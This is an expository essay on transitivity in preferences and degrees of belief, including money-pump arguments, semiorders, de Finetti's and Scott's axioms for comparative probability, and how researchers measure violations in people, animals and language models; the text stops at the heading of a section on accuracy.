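# Transitivity of Preference and Belief: What It Requires and How Violations Are Measured

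## What transitivity says about preferences and beliefs

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cem, then Ana is taller than Cem. "Is a parent of" is not, because a parent's parent is a grandparent. Most theories of rational choice assume that a rational agent's preferences are transitive. For belief, the question is whether being more confident of one thing than of another is also transitive. An agent is whatever has the preferences or beliefs, usually a person, but in some experiments an animal and recently a language model (a program that learns from a large body of text how to continue a text).

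### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preference in the technical sense as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Theorists usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, meaning that the agent finds A at least as good as B, and use it to define two other relations. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ~ B, if both hold.

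Weak preference is complete if, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, for any three options, A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. A relation that meets both conditions is a weak order, which is a ranking from best to worst that allows ties. If weak preference is transitive, strict preference and indifference must be transitive too, and an agent who strictly prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C must strictly prefer A to C.

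Economists care about weak orders because they can be represented by numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a preference relation over finitely many options has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. A utility function gives each option a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. One such function sets u(A) to the number of options that A is at least as good as, including A itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If A ≽ B fails, then by completeness B ≻ A. B's count then includes every option in A's count, plus B itself, which A's count leaves out, so u(B) > u(A).

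These numbers represent only the order of the options. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 and scores of 100, 99 and 0 represent the same ranking of three holidays, so the large gap in the second set does not mean that the last holiday is much worse than the other two. Measuring how much better one option is than another requires further assumptions, usually about preferences between lotteries.

The negative half of the theorem is the useful half for testing an agent. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no numbers satisfy that. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) gives an example in which a language model must choose among military targets that are equally useful but differ in the collateral wrong. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would damage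 an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. The model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It may offer a respectable justification for each verdict, but no scale of wrongness reproduces all three. The tester can learn this without having a view about which target is worst.

### Cycles, ties and missing comparisons

A closed chain of strict comparisons like that one is a cycle. The smallest possible cycle involves a triad, which is any three items and the three comparisons among them. A shift of attention alone can produce a cycle. A buyer might prefer car A to car B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its looks.

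Researchers mostly test triads, which is enough to detect intransitivity if the agent strictly ranks every pair, because any longer cycle then contains a cyclic triad. Suppose a cycle starts A ≻ B ≻ C and returns to A after further steps. If the agent prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If the agent prefers A to C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cyclic triad.

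Indifference can violate transitivity in a different way. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker who likes coffee black is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but the last has 999 grains and tastes sweet, so the drinker prefers the first. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, made this kind of case central to the theory of preference because people cannot discriminate utility perfectly. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, recounts Luce's own version, in which 401 cups go from one cube of sugar to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube.

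The coffee drinker violates transitivity of weak preference only mildly, and a small change to the utility function accommodates the violation. Suppose the drinker strictly prefers A to B only when u(A) exceeds u(B) by more than some threshold δ, the just noticeable difference. If each grain lowers utility by one unit and δ is 50, the drinker is indifferent between cups 0 and 50 and between cups 50 and 100, yet strictly prefers cup 0 to cup 100. Strict preference remains transitive because two gaps that each exceed δ add up to a gap that exceeds δ, so no strict cycle can occur. Luce called a relation with this structure a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, on a finite set, the semiorders are exactly the relations that a utility function with a fixed threshold can represent.

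When several unnoticed differences combine, they can make even strict preferences cyclic. The philosopher George Schumm imagined three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The red ball in box 1 is visibly nicer than the one in box 2, but the red ball in box 3 looks as good as either. The green balls follow the same pattern, with the visible difference between boxes 2 and 3, and so do the blue balls, with the difference between boxes 3 and 1. Someone who compares the boxes ball by ball finds one difference per pair and strictly prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Warren Quinn's self-torturer also has cyclic preferences. This person wears a device with a dial from 0 to 1000 and receives $10,000 for each step up, which adds a negligible amount of pain. Each step looks worth taking, but at 1000 the wearer would give back all the money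 to return to 0.

An agent may also have no view about how two options compare. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, a person choosing between destroying the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda may find neither outcome at least as good as the other. Such preferences are incomplete, but they don't violate transitivity, which applies only where A ≽ B and B ≽ C both hold. Many philosophers think that rationality does not require completeness. The more common requirement, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, is that an agent should be *able* to fill the gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

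In practice a gap and a tie are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent declines to pick. Suppose someone cannot rank a career in law against a career in music, and still cannot after the law firm adds $100 to its offer. They do prefer the better-paid law job to the original one. A researcher who records both failures to choose as indifference will find two ties and a strict preference, which violates transitivity in the same way as the coffee example. If the researcher records them as gaps, the violation disappears. Mandler (2025) proposes a test to separate the cases, in which two options are indifferent when exactly the same options are better than each and exactly the same options are worse. The law and music careers fail that test. Neighbouring cups of coffee fail it too, because cup 0 is preferred to cup 51 and cup 1 is not. On Mandler's definition the coffee drinker has missing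 comparisons but no intransitivity, so how serious the coffee case is depends partly on how one defines indifference.

Many experiments avoid the problem by not letting anyone decline to choose. de Chiusole, Stefanutti and Brancaccio (2025), in *Extracting preference relations from data*, point out that forcing one choice for every pair of options yields a complete relation by construction, whatever the person had in mind. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles. Allowing "equally good" as an answer raises the number of patterns to 27. Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021), in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, count 13 of these as transitive and 14 as not. Of the 14, two are strict cycles, six have the coffee pattern, and in the other six the agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C but calls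 A and C equal. A count of violations alone does not distinguish these three types.

### Confidence in propositions

We usually speak of belief as all or nothing, which doesn't rank the propositions a person believes. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* describes a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her brakes work. She stakes her life on the brakes every morning but would not stake it on fusion. To capture this difference, we have to say that she is more confident of one proposition than of the other, or give each a number between 0 and 1, called her credence. The first option uses a relation called comparative confidence. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* gives its basic form as an agent being at least as confident that X is true as that Y is true.

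All the earlier definitions also apply to comparisons of confidence. An agent can be strictly more confident of X than of Y, or equally confident of both. An agent's confidence would form a cycle if they were more confident that it will rain tomorrow than that the train will be late, more confident that the train will be late than that the home team will win on Saturday, and more confident of the home win than of the rain. Transitivity is one of several axioms that Bruno de Finetti laid down for comparative probability. Comparisons can be missing here too. Konek, for example, has no opinion on whether copper is more likely to pass one price than nickel is to pass another, and is not equally confident of the two either.

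Theorists disagree about how closely confidence parallels preference. De Finetti and Leonard Savage treated comparative confidence as a kind of preference. On their view, to be more confident of X than of Y is, roughly, to prefer a dollar bet on X to a dollar bet on Y. If they were right, a cycle in confidence is a cycle in preferences over bets, and any argument against one is an argument against the other. Jeffrey and James Joyce held that confidence is a judgment distinct from preference. Someone who had stopped caring about any outcome, and so had no preferences among bets, could still think rain more likely than snow. On that view, transitivity of confidence needs a defence that does not rely on betting.

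The word "transitivity" has two related uses that are not the subject here. One is the rule of entailment that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a question-answering model that answered yes to whether a sparrow is a bird, yes to whether a bird has feet, and no to whether a sparrow has feet. That is a mistake in deduction, which involves no comparison of more and less. The other use comes from the logic of belief, where an agent believes a proposition if it is true in every possible world that the agent's beliefs leave open. Logicians call those worlds accessible. If accessibility is transitive, every world accessible from an accessible world is itself accessible. Whatever the agent believes is therefore true in all of those worlds too, so the agent believes that it believes it. An agent with that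 kind of self-knowledge can still have cyclic preferences.

### Where a violation can show up

Credences are numbers, so assigning them to propositions automatically ranks the propositions. In Titelbaum's example, an agent has credence 0.6 that one party will lose an election, 0.4 that it will win, and 0.8 that human activity has warmed the planet. These numbers rank all three propositions, including pairs that the agent had never thought to compare. Comparisons that a researcher derives from such numbers cannot be intransitive, so their transitivity is not evidence that the agent is coherent. The same is true of star ratings, scores out of ten, and utilities already fitted to choices.

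A violation can appear only if the agent answers about the pairs separately or about the same items more than once. An agent that answers with numbers can still violate transitivity if it produces new numbers each time. For example, it might give X 0.6 and Y 0.5, later give Y 0.6 and Z 0.5, and later still give Z 0.6 and X 0.5. Each pair of answers is consistent on its own, but together they form a cycle, with X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X.

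Tyumeneva and Vergeles applied this reasoning to questionnaires on which students rate their reasons for studying. Such scales presuppose that each student ranks the reasons in some order. To test this, the researchers instead showed 250 students 27 pairs of reasons and asked which reason in each pair mattered more. The pairs compared interest in the subject, outside rewards such as a diploma, and social life. Of the 27 triads examined for each student, an average of about 5% were cyclic. Random choices would give 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns in a triad are cyclic. The low average seems to support the use of the scales, but students varied widely. About 60% had no cycles at all, while the highest rate for any student was 44% of triads.

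Each student in that study answered each question once. If the students were asked again, some answers would change, and "prefers A to B" would no longer describe the data very well. Researchers therefore use the choice probability p(A,B), the probability that an agent picks A when offered A and B; p(B,A) is then 1 minus p(A,B). They must estimate it from repeated trials with people or animals, but can sometimes get it directly from a language model, as Wasson and colleagues did, because the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text before it produces an answer. Transitivity then has to be restated in terms of probabilities. If an agent picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it is not obvious what should follow for A and C. The two best-known versions are weak and strong stochastic transitivity.

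Choice probabilities also show the difference between how often transitivity fails and by how much. Suppose one agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.51 each time, and another does the same with probability 0.95. If we count only which option each agent picks more than half the time, both have a cyclic triad and are equally intransitive. But the first agent is close to tossing a coin, and a slight shift in its answers would remove the cycle, while the second has a repeatable pattern that no ranking fits. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how roundworms choose between odours, notes that the usual way of sorting triads into transitive and intransitive ignores the size of the preferences. A violation rate, the share of triads that fail, therefore needs a violation magnitude beside it, in units of probability, money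 or whatever the agent's answers come in.

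## Why cyclic preferences are held to be irrational

No utility function can represent cyclic preferences, but that alone does not make them a mistake. The best-known argument that they are a mistake concerns money. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published it in 1955, using the example of a job candidate offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). When two salaries differ by only $500, the candidate chooses by rank, preferring A to B and B to C. A difference of $1,000 outweighs rank, so the candidate prefers C to A.

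### The money pump

Suppose the candidate holds offer A, has $100, and would pay a few dollars to swap any offer for one they prefer. The dean offers to replace A with C for a dollar, and the candidate accepts, leaving them with C and $99. The dean then offers B for another dollar. The candidate prefers B to C, so they accept and have $98. Finally, the dean offers A for a dollar, and the candidate accepts again. They now hold A, as they did at the start, but have only $97. After 33 of these rounds, they have $1.

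A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns the agent to its starting point with less money. The more general principle, as Gustafsson (2022) states it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, is that it is irrational to pay knowingly, in any currency one cares about, for what one could have kept for free. The argument also assumes that an agent with a strict preference would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get the better option. The size of the loss makes no difference to the argument, although economists have used such losses to construct a measure of inconsistency, the money pump index.

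### Agents who look ahead

The candidate treats each offer as if it were the last. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a sensible person would see what was coming and stop trading, and he was right about this pump. If the candidate knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the dean will leave after a refusal, they can use backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. At the third offer they would hold B and would pay a dollar for A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A with $97, while refusing it leaves them with C and $99. They prefer C, so they would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between C with $99 and A with $100, and they take C. They have paid a dollar for a job they prefer to the original one, so they have not been exploited.

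Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), revised the money pump to work against an agent who reasons backwards. His trader makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. One refusal therefore no longer secures the status quo, and the agent accepts all three trades. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), found a gap in this reasoning. It requires the agent to predict at the start that it will choose rationally everywhere, including at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. After two irrational choices in a row, an agent might well stop trusting itself to choose rationally.

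Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by asking for the money first. The candidate again holds A and $100, and knows that the dean will make up to three offers:

1. Pay $1 to keep A, after which the dean goes away.
2. If the candidate refuses, swap A for B at no charge.
3. If the candidate refuses again, swap A for C at no charge.

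At the third offer, the candidate would take C, which they prefer to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A with $99 and B with $100, so they pay the dollar. They could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

This version needs a weaker assumption about self-trust, namely that agents stay rational, and expect to stay rational, at points they can reach without an irrational choice. Suppose the candidate could reach all three offers that way. They would then know they would take C at the third, so refusing the second would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. So if they can reach the second offer rationally, they must accept B there, and knowing this makes it irrational to refuse the first. Gustafsson extends the scheme to cycles of any length by adding an offer for each extra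 option. If small changes in wealth don't alter the preferences, adding more chances to pay at the beginning can push the loss above a million dollars.

Dougherty's argument does not use backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, and owns a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla plus some money, then chocolate for strawberry plus some money, then vanilla for chocolate plus some money. Because she owns all three flavours, she can make each trade whether or not she makes the other two, and each gives her holdings she prefers. If she accepts all three, she has one pint of each again and less money. The argument works only if her ranking of flavours does not depend on how much ice cream she already has, and if accepting one trade does not cause her to accept another. It does not apply to someone whose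 preferences are cyclic over single pints but not once they own two or more. Dougherty considers such a person irrational too but has no way to extend the argument to them.

### Resolutions and luck

Edward McClennen proposed a different defence, resolute choice. The candidate could resolve at the outset to refuse every offer, and then do so. This would work, since they would keep both A and the $100. The dispute is over whether they can rationally refuse the third offer when it comes, given that they prefer C to A.

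Gustafsson considers four ways a resolution might work. The candidate might simply act against their preference, but that looks irrational if the preference already reflects everything they care about. The resolution might change the preference, in which case the candidate has escaped by giving up the cycle, as the argument's conclusion requires. It might make the later trades impossible, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. Binding oneself is then an extra option at the start, and we can describe a case in which that option is unavailable or not worth taking. Finally, the candidate might care about sticking to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that by the third offer the reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and having made it is not in itself a reason to follow it.

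That last reply will not persuade everyone, since many people treat a past decision as a reason. It rests on a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. *Money Pump with Foresight* defends a similar view, that rationality governs actions one at a time and so does not require anyone to be resolute. But if rationality merely permits resoluteness, a resolute person could keep a cycle and never pay. The version with the payment up front therefore establishes that a strict cycle cannot safely be combined with choosing only by what is still reachable. Gustafsson concludes that the cycle must be given up, whereas McClennen would instead let past decisions count in choosing.

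Gustafsson argues that preferences are irrational if some possible situation would force an agent who has them to violate a requirement of rationality, even if that situation never arises. So it doesn't matter that few people ever meet an exploiter like the dean. The exploiter must not know anything the agent doesn't, because anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader. David Lewis took a similar view of Dutch books, the sets of bets that guarantee a loss to people with incoherent credences. In a passage quoted in Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), he remarks that there "aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can refuse to deal with them. For Lewis, the victim's fault is having two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

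Exploitability would be a poor sign of irrationality if sensible preferences also led to it. Suppose an agent faces an endless series of offers, each of which adds to its money, but must return everything and pay a fee if it accepts them all. An agent who simply prefers more money seems to have reason to accept each offer. Gustafsson points out that rationality cannot require an agent with foresight to do so. If the agent expected to accept all the later offers, it would refuse the first and keep what it had. The agent still forgoes some money wherever it stops, so Gustafsson's argument must be that paying for what one could have kept is irrational, not that every failure to take an available gain is.

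### A single choice, and what counts as the same option

If losing money is only a symptom of what is wrong with cyclic preferences, it should be possible to show the fault without any trades. Gustafsson proposed such an argument in 2013. The dean offers all three contracts at once, and the candidate has to take one. Whichever they take, they prefer another. Foresight and resolve don't help, because no later offers are coming. If the argument succeeds, it shows that cyclic preferences can't serve their basic function of guiding choice.

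Levy replies that the argument infers preferences among three options too quickly from preferences between two. Offered all three, the candidate could pick at random, or could weigh the options differently because all three are available. John Broome's example of Maurice shows how weighing them differently could be reasonable. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, which seems to him cultured rather than cowardly.

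Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects on other grounds, arguing that a single choice reveals a single favourite, so a cycle can appear only over several choices. This is convincing if preferences are only what choices reveal. But Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, and a person can have three such dispositions before choosing anything. Levy's objection does not depend on which view of preference is right and is harder to answer.

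One might say that Maurice's preferences were never cyclic, because staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering are two different options. Once we list them separately, his preferences form a ranking with no cycle. But anyone can redescribe their options this way. The job candidate could insist that a full professorship offered alongside B is different from the same professorship offered alongside C. If every redescription of this kind is legitimate, no preferences are ever cyclic, so a ban on cycles doesn't rule out any preferences.

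Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A person may reasonably care about being a coward, so Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. It is not reasonable to care merely that another contract was on the desk, so the candidate's full professorship is the same outcome in both choices, and the preferences really are cyclic. Gustafsson amends the rule to treat outcomes as the same only when rationality requires indifference between them. The amendment matters if some outcomes are so unlike that rationality requires having no view about how they compare, because Broome's rule would wrongly count them as the same.

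Under this rule, Maurice may still have cyclic preferences. He dislikes cowardice, so the option he prefers to Rome is staying at home without being a coward. If he would choose mountaineering even over that, his preferences form a cycle. The rule also excludes one reply to the money pump argument, that A at a cost of a dollar becomes worse than B if A was once available for free. Gustafsson argues that caring about the earlier free offer is a form of the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let a loss they can no longer avoid affect what they do next. Similarly, for Levy's candidate, something about having three contracts on the desk must be worth caring about.

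A drawback of Broome's rule is that nobody can tell from a list of choices alone whether the preferences behind them are cyclic, because the answer depends on which differences between the options it is reasonable to care about.

### Intransitivity without a strict cycle

So far every preference in the cycle has been strict, so the agent has wanted to make every trade. The coffee drinker, who is indifferent between cups 0 and 50 and between cups 50 and 100 but prefers cup 0 to cup 100, is harder to exploit. Starting with cup 100, they would pay a dollar for cup 0. To sell them cup 0 again, the seller needs them to swap it for cup 50 and then swap cup 50 for cup 100, but an indifferent drinker has no reason to agree to either swap.

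A seller could try to break each tie by adding a small bonus or making the alternative slightly worse. Gustafsson notes that this assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove. Someone can be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar, even though they prefer the Boston trip when it is free. Claiming that the dollar must break the tie already assumes a kind of transitivity.

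Gustafsson's other argument, first published in 2010, uses gambles. Suppose a wheel can stop on red, blue or green, and the drinker thinks each colour possible. Three gambles pay out as follows.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup 0 | cup 100 | cup 50 |
| 2 | cup 100 | cup 50 | cup 0 |
| 3 | cup 50 | cup 0 | cup 100 |

Gamble 1 gives a better cup than gamble 2 on red, and the drinker is indifferent between their cups on green and blue. Under a dominance principle, one should prefer a gamble that is at least as good whatever happens and better in some event that might happen, so the drinker should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. By the same reasoning, they should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, because it gives the better cup on green, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, because it gives the better cup on blue. These strict preferences form a cycle, so a seller can repeatedly take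 the drinker's money by charging a small amount for each swap to a preferred gamble.

If rationality requires completeness, the argument establishes transitivity in full. Gustafsson defends completeness with a separate money pump. If gaps in preference are allowed, the argument shows only that an agent who finds each option in a chain at least as good as the next must not strictly prefer the last to the first. This weaker condition still rules out the coffee drinker's preferences.

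Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle but questions how widely it applies. One difficulty is that the probabilities are the agent's own. If the drinker is convinced that the wheel will never stop on red, the drinker no longer prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2, and the cycle breaks.

Mongin's more serious difficulty is that preferences can depend on which event occurs. A rock climber is choosing among Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061) for next year, without knowing how fit they will be. All three climbs will be equally dull if their fitness is excellent, and equally horrible if it is mediocre. They will care about the difference in height only if their fitness is fair, and even then they can't distinguish mountains of similar height. If each gamble's prize depends on the climber's fitness, the only strict preference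 available is between the highest and lowest mountains when fitness is fair, but a cycle of gambles needs three strict preferences. Letting a coloured wheel determine the prizes instead doesn't remove the problem, because the climber is still uncertain about their fitness whichever colour comes up.

Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope. Gustafsson's 2022 definition of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, which suggests a way around the difficulty. Climbing Mont Blanc when fairly fit and climbing it when unfit would be different prizes. But the wheel would then have to determine the agent's fitness as well as which mountain they climb, and it is not obvious that such gambles are possible.

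### Arguments against transitivity

All of this assumes that an agent with cyclic preferences is at fault. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin think that some cycles are correct. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* presents their "spectrum" argument as three claims about pain. First, any unpleasant experience is better than one that is a little less intense but lasts much longer. Second, there is a spectrum of such experiences from extreme pain to very mild discomfort. Third, very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time. Going down the spectrum one step at a time, we find that each experience is better than the next, yet the last is better than the first.

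The argument is about which options are better, not which ones people prefer. If it succeeds, a person who always prefers the better option will have cyclic preferences, and a money pump will exploit those correct preferences.

Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox*, argue that the three claims do not imply a cycle. They compare the reasoning to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise because he must always first reach the point it has just left. Suppose, for illustration, that extreme pain is 100 and mild discomfort is 1, and that any pain above 50 is worse than any amount of pain at 50 or below. Starting from 100, we can step down to 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, making each pain last long enough to be worse than the one before, but we never reach 50. All three claims are true on this scale, and "better than" is still transitive.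 A cycle does follow if we specify a finite list of pains from 100 down to 1, each better than the next. But one step in that list must cross 50, and someone who accepts that threshold will deny that the pain after that step is worse than the one before it.

Alex Voorhoeve, in *Heuristics and Biases in a Purported Counterexample to the Acyclicity of "Better Than"*, asks why the judgments behind the spectrum argument seem so convincing. He suggests that people simplify the comparisons by ignoring any respect in which the two options are similar. Two neighbouring pains are about equally intense, so people decide by duration, but pains at opposite ends of the spectrum differ too much in intensity for people to ignore it. This shortcut can produce a cycle even if the pains themselves have a consistent order. The explanation weakens the evidence for the spectrum argument, though it does not show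 that the judgments are false.

Quinn's self-torturer wears a device with a dial and gets $10,000 for each step up, which adds a negligible amount of pain. The case raises the same problem for one person's choices. If it succeeds, it shows that cyclic preferences can be a reasonable response to one's own aims, whatever is true of goodness in general. But the steps may not be entirely negligible. Gustafsson observes that two cups of coffee may taste the same when compared directly, though only one of them tastes different from a third. Neighbouring settings of the dial could differ in the same way, which would give the wearer some reason to treat them as unequal. Even so, such a slight difference hardly seems worth refusing $10,000 for, so the wearer may still want to take every step. Quinn thought the wearer should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step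 would still look attractive once they reached it. Anyone who finds that advice rational accepts a form of resolute choice, and with it McClennen's way of avoiding the money pump.

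## What transitivity requires of degrees of belief

Arguments about preference don't directly explain what is wrong with confidence that forms a cycle, as in the example of the rain, the late train and the home win, because an agent with such confidence may have no preferences. The usual explanation is that no assignment of probabilities matches the agent's opinions.

### De Finetti's axioms

Suppose a car is behind one of three doors, a, b or c. There are eight propositions about where it is, from "behind none of them", which is impossible, to "behind one of the three", which is certain. De Finetti proposed five axioms for the relation "at least as likely as" among such propositions. In the form that Konek gives them, they are:

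1. **Nontriviality.** The certain proposition is strictly more likely than the impossible one. A contestant who thought the car just as likely to be behind no door as behind some door would violate this axiom.
2. **Nonnegativity.** Every proposition is at least as likely as the impossible one. Door c may be a hopeless guess, but it can't be less likely than no door at all.
3. **Transitivity.** If door a is at least as likely as door b, and door b is at least as likely as door c, then door a is at least as likely as door c.
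4. **Totality**, or completeness. Of any two propositions, at least one is at least as likely as the other. The contestant must therefore have a view about how door a compares with "b or c".
5. **Quasi-additivity.** Adding the same outcome to two propositions that both exclude it does not change how they compare. If door a is more likely than door b, then "a or c" is more likely than "b or c".

A contestant who ranks a above b and b above c, but has no opinion on how "a or c" compares with "b or c", violates the last two axioms. The axioms still allow a contestant with this ranking to consider door a more likely than "b or c", less likely, or equally likely. Credences in a, b and c of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 make a more likely; 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 make it less likely; and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 make the two equally likely.

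A probability function p fully agrees with an agent's comparisons if X ≽ Y holds exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y). Such agreement requires transitivity. When p fully agrees with comparisons that include both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, p(X) ≥ p(Y) ≥ p(Z), so the agent must also find X at least as likely as Z. If even one triad violates transitivity, no probability function fully agrees with the agent's comparisons.

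Transitivity also lets us combine comparisons. Suppose a bettor on a four-horse race thinks horse 1 is at least as likely to win as horse 3, and horse 2 is at least as likely to win as horse 4. Quasi-additivity implies that "1 or 2" is at least as likely as "3 or 2", which is at least as likely as "3 or 4". We need transitivity to conclude that "1 or 2" is at least as likely as "3 or 4".

### A transitive ranking that no probabilities fit

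De Finetti conjectured that his axioms were sufficient as well as necessary. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959 with an example that has five possible outcomes. Let these be the possible winners of a race between horses a, b, c, d and e, and write "ac" for "a or c wins". A bettor makes four judgments:

- d is more likely than ac.
- bc is more likely than ad.
- ae is more likely than cd.
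- acd is more likely than be.

If a probability function matched the first three judgments, it would satisfy

p(d) > p(a) + p(c)
p(b) + p(c) > p(a) + p(d)
p(a) + p(e) > p(c) + p(d)

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d), which contradicts the fourth judgment.

The bettor can nevertheless satisfy all five axioms. One ranking that does so starts by giving horses a to e the weights 5, 10, 3, 8 and 6 and ordering the 32 propositions about the winner by total weight. The four comparisons above are then ties, at 8, 13, 11 and 16, and the only other ties come from adding the same horses to both sides of one of these. The bettor's judgments determine how to break every tie. Because no three propositions have the same total weight, breaking the ties can't create a cycle. The resulting ranking is complete, transitive and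 quasi-additive, so a researcher who checked every triad of the bettor's answers would find no violation, even though no probabilities fit the ranking.

Dana Scott published a condition in 1964 that closes this gap. It applies to any two equally long lists of propositions that contain the same number of truths whatever the outcome. An agent violates it by judging every proposition in the first list at least as likely as its counterpart in the second, and at least one strictly more likely. The bettor violates it with the lists (d, bc, ae, acd) and (ac, ad, cd, be). Each list contains two truths if a, c or d wins, and one if b or e wins. Scott proved that, when there are finitely many outcomes, a probability function fully agrees with an agent's comparisons if and only if they satisfy nontriviality, nonnegativity, completeness and this condition.

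Scott's axioms don't include transitivity because it follows from them. The lists (A, B, C) and (B, C, A) contain the same propositions, so they must contain the same number of true ones. Scott's condition therefore rules out judging A at least as likely as B, B at least as likely as C, and C strictly more likely than A. An agent with complete comparisons who makes the first two judgments must then also judge A at least as likely as C, as transitivity requires.

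Because the lists can be of any length, Scott's condition is an infinite family of conditions. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes an infinite scheme of this kind as the standard way to axiomatise the logic of comparative probability. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had also needed infinitely many conditions, and Peter Fishburn later studied how many of them are needed for a given number of outcomes. Conder and Slinko take up Fishburn's question in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. Looking for cyclic triads is therefore only a small part of testing whether comparisons of confidence are coherent.

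### Icard's argument from dominated choices

In 2016 the philosopher Thomas Icard gave a practical reason to have comparisons that fit a probability function. His theorem links comparisons that fit no probability function to dominated choices, which leave the agent worse off, whatever happens, than another available choice would. *Comparative Learning* (Eva 2023) compares the argument to a money pump.

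Suppose the bettor in the horse race holds four tickets, on ac, ad, cd and be, that each pay $1 if their event occurs. The bettor judges tickets on d, bc, ae and acd, respectively, to be better, and so pays a cent for each swap. But together the new tickets pay the same as the old ones whichever horse wins, so the bettor ends up four cents worse off.

A strict cycle leads to a loss in the same way. Someone who has the cyclic opinions described earlier and holds tickets on rain, a late train and a home win would pay for three swaps and end up with the same three tickets. As in Dougherty's ice cream example, the trades can happen in any order, so looking ahead does not prevent the loss.

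The argument is weaker against other violations of transitivity. An agent might find A and B equally likely, and B and C equally likely, but A more likely than C. Like the coffee drinker, this agent is certain to lose only if they accept swaps between tickets they consider equally good. An agent who finds A more likely than B and B more likely than C, but has no view on how A compares with C, is safer still, since there is no third swap to exploit. The threat of loss gives this second agent a reason not to judge C more likely than A, but no reason to judge A more likely than C. The argument establishes full transitivity only if we also assume completeness and a willingness to trade when indifferent.

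The argument also assumes that a ticket's value does not depend on which other tickets the agent holds, and that preferences among tickets reveal confidence. The second assumption fails if the prize matters more in some outcomes than in others. Someone may prefer a ticket that yields an umbrella if it rains to one that yields an umbrella if it is sunny, even though they think sunshine is more likely. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) excludes such cases with an axiom that the ranking of propositions must not depend on which prizes are used to elicit it. It also sets aside agents whose comparisons are incomplete or intransitive, so it does not defend transitivity independently.

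Even when these assumptions hold, a philosopher who separates confidence from preference, as Joyce does, can object that losing money shows only that the opinions are bad for betting. To show that they are bad as opinions, we need an argument about truth.

### The argument from accuracy

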